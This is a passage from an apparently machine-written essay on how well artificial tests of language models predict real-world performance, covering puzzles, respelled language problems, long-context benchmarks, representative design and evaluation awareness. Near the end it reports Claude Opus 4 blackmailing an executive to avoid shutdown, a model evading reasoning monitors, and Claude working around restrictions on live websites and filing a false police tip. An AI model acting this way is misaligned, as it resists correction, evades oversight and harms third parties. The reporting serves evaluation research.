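Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse and began to struggle at four disks. They rarely broke the rules but often moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

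The River Crossing results changed much more. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. That takes nearly 200 crossings, but they follow a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, repeated until everyone is over. Every actor is always with their own agent, so the model never has to check for a conflict. The hardest puzzle was five pairs with a boat for three. Its solution is much shorter but leaves very little room for error.

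The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle needs. Gemini also had little trouble with two-person boats, the size Shojaee and colleagues used for their three-pair puzzles, so the River Crossing failures of the models they tested did not reflect a limit of reasoning models in general.

Without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro later solved many more of Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks than DeepSeek-R1, one of the models in the Apple study. Most of those tasks are not the Apple puzzles, but they also require a complete plan with no invalid steps. The problem size at which a model collapses is therefore a useful measurement of that model, but it is not good evidence of a permanent barrier.

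### Giving people the same test

Shojaee and colleagues did not test people on their puzzles. Marcus argues that human mistakes don't excuse a model's mistakes, because people build computers to do repetitive calculations without errors. That is a fair point about whether to trust a model with a long procedure. But a person who makes a mistake at move 90 of a Tower of Hanoi may understand the puzzle perfectly, and the same could be true of a model.

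Testing people can also show whether a disguise makes a problem harder. Khouja and colleagues ran a randomised trial of their respelled language puzzles with 172 university graduates who spoke only English. Half received an original puzzle and half a respelled one. The puzzles came from six easy problems, and each person had up to 45 minutes to solve theirs. The average score was 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the respelled versions, a difference of 5.7 percentage points.

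The evidence for this drop is borderline. One statistical test gave p = 0.041, while another that allowed for differences between the puzzles gave p = 0.059. Only half the participants scored above the roughly 9% expected from guessing. On two of the six puzzles, people did slightly better with the new spelling.

People who received respelled puzzles tended to spend less time on them, perhaps because the strange-looking text made them give up sooner. Some may also have lost helpful clues from English. The original Ligurian puzzle contained *pásta*, for example, and one on the ancient language Umbrian included the Latin word *populum*. If so, part of the drop in human scores came from losing the help of stored knowledge, which the respelling was meant to remove.

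As a rough correction, researchers can subtract the human drop from the models' drop on the same puzzles. Khouja and colleagues report an average model drop of 8.6 points in their main text and 12.8 in an appendix, so the correction leaves between 3 and 7 points. The reasoning models dropped about as much as people did, which leaves almost nothing for them. These were easy puzzles in little-known languages, and knowledge of the language probably matters more in the Finnish or Japanese problems. The correction also assumes that strange spelling affects models and people equally, which nobody has shown.

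### Words that break into odd pieces

Strange spelling can affect models in a way that has no human equivalent. A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens before a model processes it. Common words often become a single token, but the tokeniser may split a respelled word into several pieces that don't match its grammatical parts. The model might then miss a suffix that is obvious to a human reader.

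Khouja and colleagues tested this with Aya-23-35B, a model designed for many languages. They either put a dash between all the letters of the puzzle language or forced the model to read each character as a separate token. These are the shares of answers that were exactly right:

| Puzzle text | Normal tokens | Dashes | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.7% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Respelled | 5.0% | 4.5% | 3.5% |

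Neither change improved the scores, and Khouja and colleagues conclude that tokenisation alone doesn't explain the drop. The experiment is not very convincing, though, because Aya got more than nine in ten answers wrong even on the original puzzles, which left little room to see an effect. Text split into single letters was probably also unfamiliar to the model, and the number of answers with formatting problems rose from 32 to about 290 out of 10,765.

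The gap between original and respelled puzzles also shrank, from 3.7 points with normal tokens to 0.6 with dashes. Tokenisation may have caused much of the gap, or the dashes may have made the original words harder to recognise, so that the model could no longer use what it had learned about the language.

Another test would compare the respelled versions of the same puzzle. Most puzzles have six, and some will split into more tokens than others, although the grammar is the same. If tokenisation matters, models should do worse on the versions with more tokens. Researchers could run this comparison on strong models without changing the tokenisation.

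Khouja and colleagues also gave four models part of the solution to two puzzles by writing out the reasoning steps. The models' average score on the respelled versions rose from 0.66 to 0.76. Two puzzles are too few for a firm conclusion, but the improvement suggests that working out the steps was part of the difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, giving models the method made no difference, so they more likely had trouble carrying it out.

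### Checks to make before blaming the model

A researcher can rule out many of these explanations with a few inexpensive checks:

- Confirm that every item has a solution. A simple search program would have rejected the crossings with six pairs.
- Work out how many tokens the shortest correct answer needs, leave plenty of room for reasoning, and count the answers that reach the limit.
- Ask an easy question about the rules, such as which disks can move from a given position.
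- Give both versions of the test to people, with the same instructions and enough time to finish.
- Ask for the answer in another format that needs the same ability, such as the next move from a position halfway through the puzzle.

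## What controlled tests lose in realism

A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' records needs to know how often the model will make mistakes on those records. A researcher who respells a Welsh puzzle wants to know whether a model can work out the grammar without recognising the words. One test is rarely good for both predicting a model's mistakes and explaining how it reaches its answers, because researchers usually make a test easier to interpret by removing things that ordinary work contains. Psychologists argued about this trade-off long before anyone tested a language model.

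### A defence of artificial experiments

In 1983, the psychologist Douglas Mook responded to the complaint that laboratory experiments don't generalise to the real world by arguing that experimenters often don't intend them to. They can work out what a theory implies should happen in the laboratory and check whether it does. Even a very artificial finding can be interesting because it shows "what can occur, even if it rarely does".

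Chow (1987) argues in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation* that making an experiment more lifelike can make it worse. Suppose a driver finds a wet motorway and wonders whether it rained or someone washed the road. The streets of a nearby town resemble the motorway, but either explanation could account for wet streets. Leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree look nothing like a motorway, but they are a better test because rain would wet them and a street cleaner probably wouldn't.

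Chow's example from psychology is a 1969 experiment by Saul Sternberg. People memorised one, two or four digits, then saw another digit and had to say whether it was among them. There were three theories of how they searched their memory, and each predicted a different pattern of response times:

- If people check all the digits at once, the time should not depend on how many they memorised.
- If they check one digit at a time and stop at a match, the time should rise with the number of digits, but only half as steeply when there is a match.
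- If they always check the whole list, the time should rise equally steeply with or without a match.

Few people do this kind of memory task outside a laboratory, but more natural tasks would not distinguish between the theories as clearly. Similarly, hardly anyone needs to add in base 9, but the answer, 62 in base 10 or 63 in base 9, shows which rule a model probably used.

This defence works best when a model succeeds. GPT-5.4's near-perfect score on shuffled alphabets refutes the claim that language models can't solve such problems, however odd they are. Failures prove much less. In *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, Milička (2024) points out that a prompt sets up a particular character or situation, and that saying language models cannot do something only means that researchers failed to find a prompt that gets a model to do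 it.

Mook's argument also defends only modest conclusions. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed in 2024 that an irrelevant clause could mislead many models, and that finding doesn't depend on how often such clauses occur in real questions. But they also suggested that language models are incapable of genuine logical reasoning, and tests on one kind of school arithmetic can't establish a claim about all kinds of problems.

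### The case for representative tasks

The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued from the 1940s onwards that experimenters should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. As Hammond (1998) explains in *Representative Design*, researchers may generalise only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled. Psychologists already accepted this rule for participants but ignored it for tasks. For example, a study of how well people judge character might recruit several hundred judges to assess the same person. Its results could generalise to other judges, but not to how well they would assess anyone else.

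Brunswik also objected to the mazes in which his colleagues tested rats. One path always led to food and the other never did, whereas most cues in the wild are right only some of the time. In an experiment published in 1939, he made the rewards uncertain and found that the degree of uncertainty affected learning. Many tests of language models resemble his colleagues' mazes, in that every clue is reliable and exactly one answer is correct. Using small models as stand-ins for large ones raises the same problem, because the researcher has sampled the wrong kind of model.

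Hammond is just as critical of people who defend an experiment by saying it reflects "real life", and calls the "real world" an absurd concept. They should instead name the features of the situation that would change the result. For the hospital, these might include the length of the records, the abbreviations doctors use, and how often two notes contradict each other. The hospital could then sample records that cover the usual range of each feature.

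Representative sampling has weaknesses too. In a natural sample, features vary together. The longest records often belong to the sickest patients, so if a model makes more mistakes on them, the cause could be the length or the complicated illness. Separating the two requires the kind of controlled comparison that Brunswik's critics preferred. Results from a natural sample also reflect whatever help the model gets from memorised text and stored knowledge. This makes them better at predicting the model's performance as long as the work stays the same, but the prediction may be wrong once the hospital changes its record system or starts treating a new disease.

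Brunswik's principle identifies which generalisations researchers can justify, but an artificial test may still happen to predict performance elsewhere. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) emphasises that whether a laboratory result generalises is an empirical question.

### Needles in haystacks

Some of the best evidence comes from long documents, because developers relied heavily on a very artificial test of them. In the needle-in-a-haystack test, a researcher hides a short piece of information in a mass of unrelated essays and asks the model to find it. Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *HELMET*, compared this test with more realistic tasks, such as summarising legal cases, answering questions about novels and ranking search results. They ranked 35 models on each task and calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

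ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both tests and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

With documents of about 130,000 tokens, the correlation between the needle test and the realistic tasks never exceeded 0.8. Even at 0.8, a model typically moves about six places between the two rankings of 35 models. The table gives six models' scores at this length, out of 100.

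| Model | Finding the needle | Answering from retrieved passages | Ranking passages | Answering with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 100.0 | 57.3 | 14.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 100.0 | 47.4 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2-57B | 36.0 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

Four of these six models found every needle, but of those four only GPT-4o could still cite its sources reasonably well. Gemini 1.5 Pro missed most of the needles but ranked passages better than the other five. It also averaged 91.0 on harder artificial recall tasks, so its poor result on the needle test doesn't show that it couldn't find things in a long text.

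Yen and colleagues attribute the weak correlation mainly to most models finding the needle nearly always or almost never, so the scores did little to distinguish them. Adding decoy needles spread the scores out and made them better predictors of performance on realistic tasks. Scores on questions about retrieved Wikipedia passages predicted performance on the other realistic tasks better still, probably because every passage was related to the question and could distract the model.

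These models are obsolete, but later studies have found that some artificial tests still predict performance on realistic tasks much better than others. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) describes an entirely artificial test in which the target information blends in with the surrounding text. Across 12 models, its scores correlated at 0.853 with HELMET but only at 0.559 with RULER, another artificial test. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the HELMET correlation is roughly 0.55 to 0.96.

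*A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs* (2026) reports even higher correlations for tests that each target one skill. A needle test correlated at 0.95 with average performance on realistic benchmarks, and a test of ignoring distractions at 0.94. Oolong-synth, an existing artificial benchmark, correlated at only 0.17. This study and HELMET used different needle tests and different models, which may explain why the 0.95 seems to conflict with the HELMET result. The choice of models matters a great deal. If a group ranges from very weak to very strong, almost any two tests will correlate, because strong models tend to do better at everything.

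A test that once predicted performance on realistic tasks can also stop doing so. *CoPE* (2026) compares methods for handling long texts. Every method scored nearly 100% on needle tests with up to 64,000 tokens, even on the version with decoys that had been a good predictor in 2024, but the methods differed significantly on realistic tasks.

### The right order at the wrong level

A test may rank models correctly and still mislead readers about how well the models will perform in use. If every model scored 20 points higher on an artificial test than in use, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, but the test would overestimate each model's performance by 20 points.

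*SciCoQA* (2026) tests whether models can find discrepancies between a scientific paper and its code. Some of the discrepancies are real, and the researchers inserted others. Models' detection rates for the two kinds correlated at 0.94. The study therefore recommends inserted discrepancies for comparing models, and real ones for estimating how many a model will find in practice.

Synthetic questions may rank systems reliably when the systems differ in one way but not when they differ in another. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) studied systems that search a collection of documents and pass the results to a language model. They compared questions written by people with questions written by GPT-4o. The two sets of questions gave similar rankings when the systems differed in their search settings. When the systems used different language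 models, the rankings often disagreed and were sometimes close to opposite.

All the systems did better on GPT-4o's questions than on those written by people. GPT-4o's questions tended to be about specific details, such as which award an actor won at a film festival in 2009, while people asked vaguer questions, such as how many state parks there are in Virginia. Van Elburg and colleagues also suspect that GPT-4o's style favoured some of the language models. Each comparison involved only four or five systems, so the exact correlations mean little. Four systems make six pairs, and reversing the order of one pair lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.67.

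### Cleaner tests, no better predictions

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) found no sign that removing memorisation and shortcuts from a benchmark makes it a better guide to performance on other tasks. They gave 23 open models four popular tests of common sense, revised versions of those tests, and eight other tasks that seem to need similar knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm or understanding an indirect request. The revised versions had new wording or fewer faulty questions.

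The original tests consistently predicted performance on only two of the eight tasks, one about false beliefs and one about the physical plausibility of events. On average, a model's rank changed by six places between a commonsense test and another task. The revised tests did no better overall, and one of them, WinoWhat, did much worse. It paraphrases the sentences of WinoGrande, a large test modelled on the Winograd Schema Challenge. WinoWhat's rank correlation with the false-belief task was 0.351, compared with 0.883 for WinoGrande.

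Familiar wording may be part of the reason. If it also helps models in the false-belief task, a test that removes this help will measure something narrower than the task requires. The original test may instead mostly track a model's general quality. A set of mathematics and logic questions also predicted the false-belief results, and when Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on unrelated tests, none of the correlations remained statistically significant.

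With only 23 models, that analysis could easily miss a real effect, so they also fitted a prediction to five families of models and tested it on the sixth. Without the commonsense scores, the prediction for the false-belief task was worse than guessing the average every time, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of −0.28. Adding the scores raised R² to 0.48, so they did contain useful information about that task.

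The weak results for other tasks may be partly noise. The smallest had 31 questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 50% would have a standard error of 9 points, enough to reorder a ranking. All eight tasks were also multiple-choice, so they are only a little closer to ordinary use.

Evidence from actual use is harder to find. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented cases from education, healthcare and software engineering, and finds that systems with strong benchmark results often failed to be reliably useful. Failures are more likely to be written up than successes, so these cases can't show how often this happens. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel (2026) proposes ranking agents (models that act through software tools) by how well their rank on one set of tasks predicts their rank on another. This would reward consistency rather than a high average, but buyers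 would still need the scores because an agent that consistently ranks last is also predictable.

Most benchmark designers don't check whether their results carry over to realistic work. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks published at leading conferences up to 2024 for construct validity. Construct validity is how far a score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure.

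| What the reviewers found | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Constructed tasks, at least in part | 40.7% |
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

These figures are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. Bean and colleagues also warn that a real exam can be unrepresentative. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on it wouldn't predict how a model handles larger numbers.

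### When a model recognises the test

*External validity is more than skin deep* argues that the meaning people give to an experimental situation matters more than how lifelike it looks. Something similar may be true of language models. A model may behave differently in a scenario that resembles an AI safety test than it would in a real office.

*Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, compared how a model acted when it said its situation was real and when it said it was a test. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 handles a fictional company's email and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was real or a test before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was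 a test.

The comparison isn't randomised, because the researchers grouped the runs by the model's own statements, so the groups may have differed in other ways. For example, reasoning at length might make the model both more likely to notice signs of a test and less likely to choose blackmail. Blackmail rates would then differ between the groups even if the model's belief about the test had no effect.

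| | Said "test" | Blackmail | Said "real" | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 runs with long reasoning | 100 | 5 (5%) | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| 200 runs with short reasoning | 10 | 6 (60%) | 190 | 114 (60%) |
| All runs | 110 | 11 (10%) | 290 | 119 (41%) |

The 31-point difference in the totals comes entirely from the length of the reasoning. The causation could also be reversed, if a model already inclined towards blackmail tends to write that the situation is real. Recognising the test probably explains some of Anthropic's difference of nearly 49 points, but the comparison can't show how much.

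A better experiment would randomly vary the signs that a scenario is a test, for example by making the company in the story more convincing in half the runs. Making a story more convincing usually changes other details too, so researchers have also intervened inside the model. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the developer's report on the model's tests, describes an experiment that suppressed internal representations linked to recognising artificial scenarios. Misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. This is stronger evidence of a causal effect because the researchers chose when to intervene, although suppressing a representation can have side effects.

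Newer models may make the problem worse. According to the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in a November 2026 review, the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A method that sorts runs by what the model writes will misclassify any run in which the model recognises the test without mentioning it.

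Nearly all of this evidence concerns misbehaviour. A model has less obvious reason to add numbers differently when it recognises a test, but recognition could still affect how it reads a question. For instance, a model that treats a problem as an exam question may try to use every number in it.

Researchers can't avoid the problem by just observing a model, because it produces nothing until someone sets up a situation for it. Milička argues that every prompt, even an empty one, is therefore an experiment. But building situations takes almost no effort, so researchers could write thousands of different ones instead of simulating a laboratory. That would come close to what Brunswik wanted. Lin notes a similar tension in a model's technical settings, because always choosing the most probable word makes answers highly repeatable but may be least like ordinary use.

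### What realism costs

The most realistic test of an agent lets it work on the live internet, where its mistakes affect other people. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

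Fortune described one case from July in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

That was a sensible precaution, but it makes the evaluations less like the work many customers give Claude. A copy of a website may lack working links or recent news, and these gaps could help a model recognise the test. A purely simulated test can also miss incidents like these, because researchers may not think to simulate a police tip form.

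Live websites are also poorly suited to controlled comparisons. They change between runs, so two conditions that should match may not, and a search may turn up the answer to the test question. Realistic tasks are also harder to mark. SWE-bench Verified uses bug reports from real projects, and its hidden tests rejected some correct repairs. Records of ordinary conversations avoid the artificial set-up, but only a few organisations can access many of them, and they rarely come with correct answers to mark against.

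### Controlled changes inside realistic tasks

Researchers can keep most of a realistic task and control one part of it. In HELMET, Yen and colleagues do this with novels, replacing the characters' names so that a model can't rely on what it remembers about the book. They also have models sort real questions by type, replacing labels such as "location" with numbers so that the model has to learn what each label means from examples. SynthWorlds applies the same idea to whole sets of facts, with matching real and invented articles.

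The hospital could combine both kinds of evidence. It might take 200 typical records and measure how often the model makes a serious mistake, which gives the prediction it needs. It could then copy each record, change one note so that it contradicts another, and compare the summaries of the two versions. The difference would show how much contradictions hurt the summaries of otherwise ordinary records. The edits need care, because a changed date of birth, for example, may conflict with the patient's age three pages later.

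In tests of agents, a recording can replace a live system. Hammond describes studying weather forecasters by replaying real radar images to them, which keeps the situation representative and identical for everyone. Researchers could save a website as it was on one day and give every model the same copy. Nobody outside the test would receive a false tip. But a recording can't show how the system would have responded to actions nobody took while it was being made, and researchers often most want to study those unexpected actions.

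### Problems nobody had solved

Open research problems are as realistic as a test of mathematics can be, and a model can't solve them by recalling a published proof, because none exists. In 2026, AI systems proved several famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis in November.

Some of these results also went against expert opinion, which makes pattern matching an even less likely explanation. In November, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* explains that many researchers had expected it to be 2. A system that reproduced the prevailing view in its training text would have tried to prove the wrong value. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reports that the complexity theorist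 Dana Moshkovitz said the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released introduces a completely new construction.

Even when a problem has no published solution, some of the ideas in a model's answer may have come from other people's work. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses the company of taking up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model. Outsiders can't check these claims without the training data and the system's records.

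Even an undisputed proof doesn't show which ability produced it. About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. They could have succeeded by inventing a method, recalling thousands of known techniques, or trying a vast number of combinations and discarding the failures. People also contributed to other projects, such as the proof of a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, where the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided Google DeepMind's agents. The published successes also don't show how many other problems the systems attempted, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

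One proof is enough for Mook's purpose because it shows what an AI system can do. To find out why the system succeeded, researchers would need to rerun it with fewer agents, without a proof checker, or without access to a key earlier paper. They would have to use the original model, because later models may have been trained on the published proof.
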